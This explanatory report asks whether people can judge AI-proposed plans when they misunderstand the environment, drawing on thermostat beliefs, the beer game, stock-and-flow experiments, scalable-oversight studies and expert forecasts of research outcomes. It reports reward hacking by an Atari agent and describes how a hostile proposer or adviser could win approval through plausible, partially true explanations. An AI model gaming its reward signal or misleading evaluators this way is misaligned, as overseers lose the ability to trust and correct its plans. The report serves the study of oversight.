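# Can people judge whether an AI's plan will work in an environment they do not understand?

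## What it means to judge a plan without knowing how its environment works

A person who approves a plan is predicting what will happen when someone carries it out. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now propose many kinds of plans, from software changes to laboratory experiments, and people often have to accept or reject them before seeing the results. They may know exactly what they want and still decide wrongly because they misunderstand how the environment will respond.

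An ineffective plan for heating a house can sound sensible to someone who doesn't know how the furnace works. Suppose someone comes home to a cold house, wants it at 20°C as soon as possible, and sets the thermostat to 30°C, intending to turn it down once the rooms feel warm. With an ordinary furnace this saves no time, because the thermostat only switches the furnace on and off, and the furnace gives out heat at the same rate whatever the setting. If the person forgets to turn the thermostat down, the house keeps heating up to 30°C.

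Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed people in Michigan about their heating. He used the name "valve theory" for the mistaken belief that a thermostat works like a tap, letting out more heat the further it is turned. He estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held it. One informant remembered from childhood that the vents felt hotter or cooler at different settings, which seemed to support the theory. Kempton also thought the theory might work perfectly well from day to day, which may be why it survives. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, a later British study, also found householders with distinct and inaccurate ideas of how their heating worked.

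### True value and judged value

This report uses notation from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. The *state* s is the condition of the environment at a given moment, such as the temperature of each room and whether the furnace is running. An *action* a is something one can do in that state. The *environment dynamics* are the rules by which the state changes in response to actions. They are written T(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ comes next if one takes action a in state s. A *plan* π is a proposed way to reach a stated goal, either a sequence of actions or a policy for choosing actions as the situation develops. A *reward function* R scores each step by how well it serves that goal. The *evaluator* is whoever judges the plan or its result. Researchers call the evaluator a "judge" when two AI systems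 debate in front of the evaluator, and an "overseer" when the evaluator supervises an AI agent in training.

The plan's true value is the total reward one should expect under the real dynamics:

V(π) = E [ Σ R(s, a, s′) ], with each s′ drawn from T_real(s′ | s, a)

The judged value is the same expectation under the dynamics that the evaluator believes in:

V̂(π) = E [ Σ R(s, a, s′) ], with each s′ drawn from T_believed(s′ | s, a)

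R is identical in the two expressions, so any gap between them comes from T. Suppose the cold householder scores a plan as minus the number of minutes the house takes to reach 20°C, and the furnace needs 40 minutes at either setting. Both plans are then worth −40. A householder who believes the valve theory might expect the higher setting to take 20 minutes, score it at −20, and prefer it. Thinking harder about the goal would not correct this error, because it comes from a false belief about the furnace.

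The split between real and believed dynamics comes from *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), which used it to explain why people handle machines badly. An action that looks foolish under the real dynamics may be close to the best choice under the dynamics the person has in mind. The paper cites an older finding that people judge thrown objects in a way closer to Aristotelian physics than to Newton's, because they tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. Although Reddy and colleagues were concerned with people who act, the same two expressions can be used for someone approving a plan.

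An evaluator may also not know the goal or the plan's result. A householder who does not know what temperature they will find comfortable is uncertain about the goal, and therefore about R. A householder whose only thermometer hangs above a radiator may see a reading of 20°C while the bedrooms are still cold. These kinds of ignorance compound, because a person who cannot see a plan's result has little chance of correcting a false belief about the dynamics.

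### How much an approval tells you

The *false approval rate* is the share of failing plans that an evaluator accepts, or the share of wrong answers that an evaluator accepts as right. Statisticians call it the false positive rate. As a made-up example, suppose that 30 of every 100 proposed plans would work, and that an evaluator accepts 80% of the working plans (24) and 40% of the failing ones (28). Then 24 of the 52 accepted plans work, or 46%. If the false approval rate rises to 60% and nothing else changes, the evaluator accepts 42 failing plans along with the 24 working ones, and only 36% of accepted plans work. Accepting plans without evaluating them would give 30%.

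The general rule is easiest in odds:

odds that an accepted plan works = odds that any plan works × (acceptance rate for working plans ÷ false approval rate)

In the first case, the odds that an accepted plan works are 3:7 times 2, or 6:7. The evaluator's judgment affects these odds only through the ratio in the brackets, and an aid that makes people more willing to accept any plan can lower that ratio. If a persuasive explanation raised acceptance of working plans from 80% to 95% but also raised the false approval rate from 40% to 60%, the evaluator would accept more of the working plans, but only 40% of the accepted plans would work.

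Overall accuracy can hide this. The first evaluator above judges 66 of 100 plans correctly, while someone who rejects every plan unread judges 70 correctly. The share of plans that would work also matters. If only 10 in 100 would work, 18% of the first evaluator's approvals would be correct.

### Approval as a training signal

Developers also use evaluators' judgements to train AI systems, and the timing of those judgements matters. *Approval feedback* is a training signal based on an evaluator's judgement of an action, made without seeing its consequences. *Outcome feedback* is a training signal based on what someone observes after the action. For example, telling the householder that 30°C sounds like a good idea is approval feedback, while timing how long the house takes to warm up is outcome feedback.

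An evaluator's false belief about the dynamics directly affects approval feedback but may not affect feedback on completed runs. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) makes a closely related point about robots that learn from people. Someone demonstrating a task has to plan a path through the environment using their own idea of its dynamics, whereas someone comparing two completed runs needs no such idea because the environment has already responded. The paper presents this as a consequence of its model of human choice. It holds only if the evaluator can see everything that matters, and a recording of a run would not show damage that appears a month later.

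*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model to produce what human evaluators rate highly. In the usual arrangement, described in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and the agent then learns to score well with the reward model. This is approval feedback if the raters see a written plan, and outcome feedback if they see a finished job. Either way, the agent may learn *reward hacking*, scoring well on the training signal without doing what its designers wanted. The paper reproduces an example from Atari games, where an agent trained against a fixed reward model earned more and more predicted reward while its real game score fell sharply.

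### Testing oversight with people who lack the expertise

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot reliably evaluate unaided. These methods include debate between two AI systems and decomposition, which splits a judgement into smaller questions. They are hard to test because nobody can tell whether a method worked on a task that nobody can evaluate.

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this called *sandwiching*. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who score the result only at the end. The non-experts stand in for humanity facing a more capable AI, except that here someone can check the result. These non-experts may have an *information gap*, where they lack facts that the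 AI has, or a *capability gap*, where they reason less well than the AI even with the same facts.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version at the AI company Anthropic. Their participants answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of which needed specialised knowledge. They also answered questions about 5,000-word stories under a five-minute limit, which was too little time to read the whole story. Participants did this both alone and while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. The researchers used published answers in place of the experts.

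| | Exam questions: accuracy | Exam questions: calibration error | Timed stories: accuracy | Timed stories: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 6 | 49% | 17 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 66% | 16 | 67% | 17 |
| People with the model | 75% | 12 | 77% | 7 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | – | 94% | – |

*Calibration* is how closely an evaluator's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Bowman and colleagues grouped answers by stated confidence, measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, so a lower score means better calibration. With the model's help, participants became more accurate and much more confident on both tasks. Their calibration improved on the stories, where their average confidence rose from 38% to 75%, close to their accuracy. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from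 54% to 80% and came to exceed their accuracy. Among the exam questions where the participants' pooled vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was wrong on 19%. Some participants had accepted false claims that the model made confidently and plausibly.

The experiment was small, with only four people per task after it dropped the strongest performer from each group for knowing or reading too much to count as a non-expert. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which no one supervising a system with truly superior abilities would. The experiment tested answers to questions, which differ from plans whose success depends on an environment.

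### Whether evaluating is easier than producing

Much work on oversight assumes that judging is easier than doing. Leike and colleagues write that for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior." Their comparison is finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find such a trip, but anyone can check a proposed one quickly. The evaluator also doesn't need to know which of an agent's many actions led to success, because the agent learns that in training. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike says that finding a bug in a large body of code is hard, but confirming one that somebody has pointed out is much easier. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei adds the examples of sudoku and a website that takes engineers years to build but a visitor moments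 to check.

All of this concerns finished things, such as a completed sudoku, which people can inspect in a way they cannot inspect an untried plan. The assumption therefore gives less reason to think people can judge plans. Leike and colleagues also acknowledge that people cannot always evaluate outcomes unaided, for instance when the effects come late, as with a new gene released into an ecosystem. They propose training agents on simpler tasks to help the person evaluate the next agent, but leave open whether mistakes would accumulate from one agent to the next.

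The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the hope is misplaced. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he traces most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, who led early work on RLHF, to this question. Wentworth expects that a close study of almost anything in his house, such as the keyboard, the carpet or the refrigerator, would reveal flaws he would gladly have paid to avoid. He bought these things anyway because he did not know what to pay attention to, and manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers do not notice. He expects the same problem when people hand AI safety research over to AI. Comments on the essay describe other kinds of ignorance. A shopper may not understand their own long-term values well enough to know which refrigerator best serves them. A worker who made one of a hundred parts in a failed product may be unable to tell, even afterwards,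 whether that part caused the failure.

Wentworth tried to test one case at home. A portable air conditioner with a single hose blows indoor air out of the window, which draws warm air in from outside through gaps elsewhere. Buyers feel the cool air from the machine but do not connect the warm air with it. In *Preregistration* (2022), Wentworth predicted that a second hose would increase the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature by at least half, and probably double it; Christiano expected an increase of 33–43%. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports gains of 10% and 19%, depending on fan speed. Wentworth then noticed that the room stayed well below the outdoor temperature even with the machine off. When he took that as his baseline, the second hose roughly doubled the cooling, but he had not registered this analysis in advance and told readers to be suspicious of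 it. Critics pointed out that the one-hose machine did cool the room, so it is an imperfect example of a product that fails its buyers. It better illustrates how hard prediction can be, since both men had argued over the physics in detail and still mispredicted a simple test in a bedroom.

Part of the disagreement is over two different claims, which can both be true. Checking work may well take less effort than doing it, and a given evaluator may still check too poorly to be relied on. The false approval rate depends only on how well the evaluator checks.

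In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that people should mainly picture the problem as an AI taking many actions, any one of which a person could eventually understand, but with more time than anyone can spend on every action. He grants that some actions would be too subtle to understand with any amount of resources. But for early powerful systems, not much cleverer than people, he finds it implausible that a project would miss a dangerous action if it put all its resources into checking that one action, and very plausible that it would miss one in the few minutes or hours that each action gets in practice. On this view, oversight methods are useful mainly because they reduce the resources needed to reach a given quality of judgement.

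In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that help of this kind will always be enough. He imagines a giant team of average workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, trying to evaluate a new piece of string theory. They seem likely to struggle even if the job is split into small parts and they can listen to AIs debate it, and he suspects that string theorists might struggle just as much to evaluate superhuman string theory. He considers it an open question how far these methods can go, but is more hopeful about using them to evaluate research at the level of the best human experts. He also notes that evaluators seldom rely on the work alone. Someone who cannot follow a string theory textbook can still consider which professors wrote it and whether their peers reviewed it.

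Wentworth criticizes the original hope most sharply in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He points out that computer scientists define the class containing problems like the round trip by how easy solutions are to check, so it is no surprise that checking is easier than solving there. Outside that class, checking can be harder than generating. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can determine whether any given program will stop.

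The best reply beneath the post is that an evaluator can send back whatever they cannot follow and ask for something plainer. This lowers the false approval rate but also rejects some plans that would have worked. Someone responded that a hostile proposer will look for plans that seem plain but are not. The discussion then narrowed to whether there are many flaws that people fail to recognise even after someone points them out. One participant had looked at entries to a contest for deceptively harmful code and found the tricks fairly easy to see once explained. Another objected that people would mostly miss the kind of flaw being discussed, so not having encountered any is weak evidence that they are rare. The first participant suggested looking at fields where the truth comes out independently of anyone's judgement, such as computer security, where someone can settle a dispute about a security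 hole by breaking in.

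## People controlling simulated systems they do not understand

Psychologists and management researchers have measured for decades how people control simulated systems they do not understand, with no AI involved. The simulations have clear goals and rules that the researchers know, so the researchers can compare people's decisions with better ones and often trace what went wrong. Most of the systems have delays between an action and its effect. Many also involve accumulation, where a quantity builds up or drains over time, and feedback, where the results of earlier actions change the conditions for later ones.

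### The beer distribution game

In the beer distribution game, which MIT developed to teach management students, four players run a supply chain. The retailer sells beer to customers and orders more from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. Each week, every player fills incoming orders and then decides how many cases to order or, at the factory, how many to brew. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case on backorder costs $1.00. The team tries to minimize its total cost.

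Every player starts with 12 cases of beer. Customers buy 4 cases a week until week 5, when they start buying 8 a week for the rest of the game. Beer arrives three or four weeks after a player orders it, or later if the supplier has run out. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players may not talk to each other. They do know about the delays, because the organisers explain the supply chain beforehand and the players move the beer along a board themselves.

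In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) analysed 11 games in which 44 students and business executives managed a simulated beer supply chain. When stocks ran out, players ordered more and more beer, and then far too much arrived. The swings in orders grew from retailer to factory, a pattern supply-chain researchers call the *bullwhip effect*.

| Average over 11 games | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory | Team |
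|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weekly order (cases) | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 | – |
| Largest backlog (cases) | 25 | 46 | 45 | 23 | – |
| Largest stock (cases) | 20 | 41 | 49 | 50 | – |
| Cost | $383 | $635 | $630 | $380 | $2,028 |
| Benchmark cost | $46 | $50 | $54 | $54 | $204 |

Most players ordered too much because they didn't fully account for beer that was already on its way. Suppose a player is 12 cases short and deliveries take three weeks. The player orders 12 extra cases, then another 12 in each of the next two weeks because nothing has arrived. Eventually 36 extra cases arrive to fill a gap of 12. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes.

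He fitted a simple rule to each player's orders:

weekly order = expected demand + α × (target − cases in stock − β × cases on order)

Here α is the share of the shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account. A player with β = 1 counts every case on order, while a player with β = 0 ignores orders until they arrive. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players had a β above two-thirds. On average, the rule accounted for 71% of the variation in a player's orders. One factory player with a β of zero never received an order for more than 20 cases a week from the distributor, but placed orders that peaked at 50 and ended up with 69 cases in stock. Another factory player, with a β of about 1, kept orders steadier than the distributor's, which reached 50.

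Teams spent about ten times the benchmark cost. The true optimum was too complex to calculate, so Sterman set the benchmark by using a computer to find the lowest-cost version of the ordering rule, which used only information the players also had. The true optimum may be cheaper, but he chose the best version using the actual pattern of demand, which no player knew in advance, so part of the tenfold gap comes from hindsight. He also dropped 37 of his 48 games because of bookkeeping errors, which were slightly more likely in the costliest games.

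Players saw their results every week but mostly misunderstood what caused them. When Sterman asked them afterwards to sketch customer demand, most drew it rising to a peak of between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsing. They blamed the customers for their costs, and many thought better forecasts would have helped. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, Croson and Donohue (2006) tested a similar remedy. They told all the players how likely each level of demand was, but the bullwhip effect persisted.

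### Why a tank can fill while its inflow falls

The beer game has so many moving parts that players might fail simply because they cannot keep up. Stock-and-flow tasks remove nearly all of them. A *stock* is a quantity that accumulates, such as the water in a tank, and *flows* are the rates at which it fills and drains. Suppose a tank holds 100 litres. Over four minutes the inflow falls steadily while the outflow stays the same:

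| Minute | Inflow (litres) | Outflow (litres) | Change | Level at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5 | +7 | 107 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | 112 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | +3 | 115 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | +1 | 116 |

The level has risen every minute, even though the inflow has halved, because more water always entered than left. It will start to fall only when the inflow drops below 5 litres a minute. People who expect it to fall sooner assume that the level follows the same pattern as the inflow. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, call this assumption the *correlation heuristic*. It often works in daily life, which may be why people rely on it.

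Cronin and colleagues gave a very similar problem to graduate students at MIT. The students saw a graph in which the number of people entering a shop each minute fell towards the number leaving, and had to draw the number of people inside. The right answer is a curve that rises more and more slowly. Of the students who saw this version, 44% got it wrong, but only a third of the wrong answers showed the number falling. Nearly half correctly showed it rising, but as a straight line.

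This was one of eight patterns that the researchers divided among 282 students. When the flows were constant, 83% answered correctly, but only 19% did with the hardest pattern, in which the number entering rose along an S-shaped curve. Across all eight, 54% were right, and 71% of the wrong answers copied the shape of the inflow or of the *net flow*, the difference between inflow and outflow.

These experiments followed one by Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000), who showed graduate students at an elite university a picture of a bathtub and graphs of the water flowing in and out. Fewer than half correctly sketched the amount of water in the tub. In another task, Cronin and colleagues gave 173 graduate students a graph of people entering and leaving a department store over 30 minutes. Almost all could say when the most people entered (96%) and left (95%). But only 44% could say when the most people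 were inside, and 31% when the fewest were. The store is fullest when the two lines cross, because from then on more people leave than enter. The most common mistake was to pick the minute when the store was filling fastest.

All the students had taken calculus, and the task required no calculation. They had every fact they needed, so their difficulty was a capability gap. Beer game players also had an information gap, because most of them could not see customer demand. Students who received the same kind of data as a table or as text did no better than those who received graphs. Some of the errors may still be due to the graphs, which critics say may hide what people understand about accumulation.

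### Dörner's simulated communities

The psychologist Dietrich Dörner put people in charge of much larger systems because he had noticed that people who wrote to newspapers about complicated political problems tended to believe they could do better if given the chance. *The logic of failure* (Dörner, 1990) describes experiments with computer simulations of a small town and a developing country, among others. Participants had to look for information, form hypotheses about how the system worked, and plan under uncertainty.

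In one simulation, 48 people each served as mayor of a town for ten years, with control over spending and a town-owned watch factory. Many ruined the town's economy and left high unemployment and unhappy citizens, according to *Dietrich Dorner* (2008), a summary of his work. Others did better with the same town. In the simulated region of Tanaland, one participant improved medical care and the food supply. People lived longer and had more children, until the population outgrew its food supply and famine followed. Each measure had worked as intended, but the participant had not foreseen their combined effect.

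*notes on the logic of failure* (2016), a reader's summary of Dörner's book, lists errors about goals as well as dynamics. People overlook goals they are already meeting, so a plan to stop insects eating crops may destroy an ecosystem because nobody listed protecting it as a goal. After a failure, some people redefine the goal, for example by arguing that a famine is desirable because it corrects an imbalance in the population. These errors make Dörner's results harder to interpret than Sterman's, because a ruined town may reflect a false belief about the environment's dynamics, a forgotten goal, or both.

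### Attempts to improve performance

Cronin and colleagues tried several ways to help people with the department store task. The table gives the percentages of people who correctly said when the store was fullest and when it was emptiest.

| Change to the task | Without it: fullest / emptiest | With it: fullest / emptiest |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes of data instead of 30 | 44% / 31% | 52% / 41% |
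| Bar graph instead of line graph | 52% / 41% | 69% / 55% |
| Table instead of line graph | 52% / 41% | 54% / 45% |
| Bathtub instead of store | 22% / 17% | 23% / 31% |
| Leaving early as a reward for correct answers | 19% / 22% | 16% / 13% |
| Simple practice problem first | 8% / 16% | 27% / 38% |

None of these differences was statistically significant at the 5% level, though the practice problem and the bar graph came close on at least one question. Some groups were small (the bathtub group had 13 people), so the experiments could easily have missed a modest benefit. The starting scores differ because the participants came from three universities.

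Feedback helped more, but slowly. In the experiment that rewarded people with an early exit, a researcher marked wrong answers without explaining them, and participants could try again for up to an hour. After two attempts, 28% had correctly said when the store was fullest. After six attempts 81% had, and nobody else did in the remaining time. Someone approving a plan with serious consequences would rarely get six attempts. Some participants may also have found the right minute just by ruling out others.

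The practice problem came closest to teaching people how the system worked. It described a store that began empty, with 10 people entering and 5 leaving every minute, and asked how many people were inside at each minute. The answers are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Almost half the participants got this wrong, and most of those wrote 5 every time. Of those who got it right, 53% then correctly said when the store in the main task was fullest, compared with none of those who got it wrong. The exercise may have taught some of them the principle, or they may already have understood it.

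In *Learning in Dynamic Simulation Games*, Bakken (1989) found that players whose written reports showed a better understanding of a simulation also performed better in it. Earlier experiments by Donald Broadbent and others had found no such link, which Bakken attributes to their simpler tasks. His result suggests that understanding matters, but it is a correlation, and playing well may have helped people understand the game as much as understanding helped them play.

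Before his beer game study, Sterman had people make investment decisions in a simulated economy. Each person played alone, with perfect information and no time limit, yet they still produced large cycles of boom and bust. As in the beer game, they underestimated delays and failed to allow for decisions that had not yet taken effect. Cronin and colleagues think the greatest challenge for future research is finding effective ways to teach accumulation.

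### From controlling a system to approving a plan

The beer game players and Dörner's mayors had to act, and their early mistakes changed the situations they faced later. Someone judging a written plan only has to predict its results, so their task is closer to the stock-and-flow tasks.

Suppose someone proposes to lower the water in the tank by cutting the inflow from 12 litres a minute to 6. The plan would fail, but an evaluator who relies on the correlation heuristic would approve it. In the matching shop problem, about 15% of the students drew a falling line, so they would presumably have approved such a plan. Most of the other students who drew the wrong path drew it rising, and would have rejected the plan despite their mistake. The false approval rate can therefore be much lower than the error rate on a more detailed question. This is an inference from the drawings, because the students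 were never asked to judge a plan.

People make the same mistake about real policies. Cronin and colleagues cite experiments in which most adults expected the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere to follow the path of emissions. At the time, greenhouse gases were being emitted about twice as fast as natural processes removed them. Holding emissions steady would therefore not have stopped the amount from rising, but someone who made this mistake could approve it as a plan to do so.

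Asking more people would not necessarily help, because they tend to make the same mistake. On the hardest of the eight patterns, about 72% of all the students drew the same wrong shape, so a majority vote would have chosen it. Their confidence might not reveal the problem either, because many participants felt sure of wrong answers, and in the feedback experiment many reacted with disbelief when they learned of their errors. However, the researchers did not measure how closely confidence matched accuracy.

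The participants also had no expert adviser, and few had long experience of the systems, unlike scientists who forecast experiments in their own field. An honest adviser could point out that the tank plan's inflow of 6 litres a minute is still more than the outflow of 5, which is much easier to check than to notice. But an adviser who wanted the plan approved could truthfully say that it halves the inflow, without mentioning the outflow.

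## Experts predicting which experiments and research ideas will succeed

A research proposal is a plan for an environment that nobody fully understands, unlike the beer game and the tank problems, whose designers knew every rule. Anyone with the time and money can still check the proposal by carrying it out. Its evaluators are better prepared than most players of the beer game, because many have spent years running similar experiments and seeing how they turned out.

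### Carrying out ideas that reviewers had already scored

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out 43 ideas that experts had already scored as written proposals. The ideas came from the team's earlier experiment, in which an AI system and specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, each proposed projects. All the projects were about new ways of prompting language models and were meant to take no more than three months. Reviewers who did not know which ideas came from the AI had judged its ideas more novel than the specialists' and had also given them higher average scores for excitement and expected effectiveness.

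Of the 43 ideas, 24 came from the AI system, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 19 came from people. Each of 43 researchers named their preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics, without learning whether a person or the AI had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments, and each wrote a short paper on the results. Then 58 new reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, scored the papers, with four or five reviewers per paper.

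| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | Change | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. If the second group of reviewers had simply been harsher, both sets of scores should have fallen by about the same amount.

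The effectiveness scores matter most here, because the first group was forecasting results and the second was rating actual ones. On the second group's form, a 6 meant noticeable improvements over existing methods on some tests, a 5 meant mixed results, and a 3 meant mostly no improvement. By that scale, the first group expected the AI's ideas to bring noticeable improvements, but the results were on average somewhat worse than mixed.

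After execution, the AI's ideas scored lower than the human ideas on every measure, but this reversal is much less certain than the drop in the AI ideas' scores. None of the differences is statistically significant when each idea counts once. When each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the human ideas score significantly better on everything in the table except novelty, but reviews of the same paper are not independent. Si and colleagues describe this evidence as mixed.

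The human ideas kept almost the same average effectiveness, but this does not show that reviewers can forecast human ideas well, because an average can stay the same even if every individual forecast is wrong. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for the AI's ideas, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Among the AI's ideas, those that reviewers found more exciting on paper tended to be the less exciting ones afterwards, with a correlation of −0.32. With so few ideas, each of these figures could easily be off by 0.4, and disagreement among reviewers would weaken any correlation. Still, the results show no sign that reviewers could tell which human ideas would work.

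### Did the researchers change the ideas?

The AI's ideas might have scored badly because the researchers who carried them out changed them. Si and colleagues allowed changes to the details of an experiment but not to the method it was testing, and they checked every proposed change. The researchers made an average of 2.9 changes to each human idea and 3.1 to each AI idea, mostly to the datasets, models and wording of prompts. Some changes fixed plans that nobody could have followed as written. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist, and another on two datasets that lacked the information it needed. The team dropped another idea because it was so vague that the researcher would have had to invent the method.

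The second group of reviewers also scored how faithfully each paper followed the original idea. Papers based on human ideas scored 6.5 out of 10, and those based on AI ideas scored 6.4. The average score for code quality was the same for both.

Six of the AI's ideas proposed recruiting people to judge a model's output, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. They made no such change to the human ideas. One of the six had received a high excitement score in large part because it planned to use native speakers of several languages, and a later reviewer complained that nobody had checked the output by hand. But when Si and colleagues left out these six ideas, the average drops in score for the remaining AI ideas were slightly larger. Effort is harder to rule out as a cause of the drops. The researchers who received AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them,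 compared with 113 hours for human ideas, although they also said they knew their topics better.

### What the first reviewers could not see

The first reviewers had no results, and many of them wrote as though the experiments would succeed. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". The same reviewer had just called the outcome hard to predict and said the method might not work at all. A score given on that assumption measures how good the paper would be if the plan worked, and is little evidence of whether it will.

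The first reviewers also rarely discussed experimental design. Reviewers who saw the finished work noticed unusual ways of measuring success, missing comparisons with established methods, high computing costs and results that might not hold elsewhere. Some of these faults were probably visible in the proposals, so the first reviewers may have missed problems they could have caught, in addition to those they could not have known about.

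This explains why scores might fall after execution, but not why they fell further for the AI's ideas than for the experts', since both faced the same scrutiny. Si and colleagues found that people were better at proposing experiments that were practical to run. Experts may also discard many ideas they expect to fail before writing one down, so their proposals reflect experience a reviewer cannot see. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, and newer models may propose ideas that hold up better when tested.

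### Choosing the better of two ideas

Review scores depend partly on taste. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used a more objective measure in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from AI papers, such as two ways of getting a language model to break its safety rules, and asked which had done better on most of the standard tests, or *benchmarks*, in the paper. They left out ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

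Twenty-five NLP researchers, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs in total. The five researchers on a topic each judged all of its pairs. For each pair, they read descriptions that left out the results, then made a prediction and gave a reason, which took about nine minutes. The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about as often as a coin toss would be.

If choosing one idea from a pair counts as approving it and rejecting the other, the experts approved 49% of the better ideas and 51% of the worse ones. A developer who carried out only the ideas the experts approved would have done no better than by picking at random.

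Forty-five pairs leave a lot of uncertainty. If p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of pairs, then:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) ÷ n ) = √( 0.489 × 0.511 ÷ 45 ) ≈ 0.075

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors, or 15 percentage points, on either side of the estimate, so it runs from roughly 34% to 63%. Votes by such experts could therefore be somewhat better than chance on pairs like these, but they are unlikely to be right 70% of the time.

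Wen and colleagues also calculated accuracy using only the most accurate expert on each topic. This raised it to 60.0%, which they present as a ceiling for human performance. But they picked the best expert using the same pairs on which they measured accuracy, and each topic had only about nine. If five people guessed independently on nine pairs, the best score would average about 69%, so the 60.0% is not evidence that any of the experts had skill.

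The experts also agreed with one another only a little more than they would have by guessing. Each expert's answer matched the majority vote 75% of the time, but that vote included the expert's own answer, and five people answering by coin toss would match their majority 69% of the time. In the stock-and-flow tasks, by contrast, people often made the same mistake.

When Wen and colleagues looked separately at pairs in which the idea with more complex mathematics had performed worse, they found that people often made the same mistake of favouring the complex idea. Readers can tell from a description that a method is mathematically sophisticated, but not whether it works, and may treat its sophistication as a sign that it does. However, anyone who favours complex ideas will do badly on pairs chosen because the complex idea had performed worse. Measuring the overall harm of this preference would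 also require counting the pairs where it led people to the right answer.

The 45 pairs may have been unusually difficult. The paper's introduction calls them a challenging subset, although its method description mentions only sampling 6 to 12 pairs from each topic. The experts also spent only nine minutes on each judgment, and a research group deciding how to spend months of work would presumably take longer.

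### Models trained on past results

Wen and colleagues also trained a model to make the same predictions. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which means they trained it further, using 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas with known winners. They also gave the system a tool that searched for related papers from before June 2024 and summarised them. Every pair used for testing included at least one idea published after that date, so that the answers were unlikely to be in the model's training data.

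| | Test pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, majority vote | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert in each topic | 45 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with paper search | 45 | 64.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with paper search, before fine-tuning | 1,585 | 51.9% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with paper search | 1,585 | 77.0% |

The model's 77% accuracy on the full set is uncertain by about two points either way, but no people attempted that set. On the 45 pairs that both judged, the model was right on seven more than the experts' vote, a lead of 16 points. That lead is uncertain by about 20 points either way if the model and the experts made their mistakes independently. The model probably predicts better than the experts did, but this comparison alone does not establish that.

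Nearly all the improvement came from training on past results. Other leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did little or no better than chance even with the same search tool. Training GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering did not help, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of the reasoning it had to learn from. The trained model may have learned which kinds of methods tend to win without learning why. The researchers tested it against 289 possible shortcuts, such as favouring ideas with a novel architecture. For 255 of them, the model was still right at least 62% of the time on pairs where the shortcut would have picked the losing idea. The researchers say they cannot rule out other shortcuts. The system also gives no reasons that people can check, so anyone using it has to rely on its track record.

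They then tested the model on unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, half from an AI system and half from people. The model predicted whether each idea would beat an existing method and was right on 21 of 33 (63.6%), with a margin of error of about 16 points either way. This result is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the new ideas succeeded. If 60% of them had beaten the existing method, always predicting success would have been almost as accurate.

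Newer models have done well against experts at the related task of directing a whole series of experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models and 24 experts on eight AI research problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. The person or model decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on a single H100, a processor widely used to train AI. At least two experts attempted each problem, and *TasteVal* compared the models with the best expert attempt.

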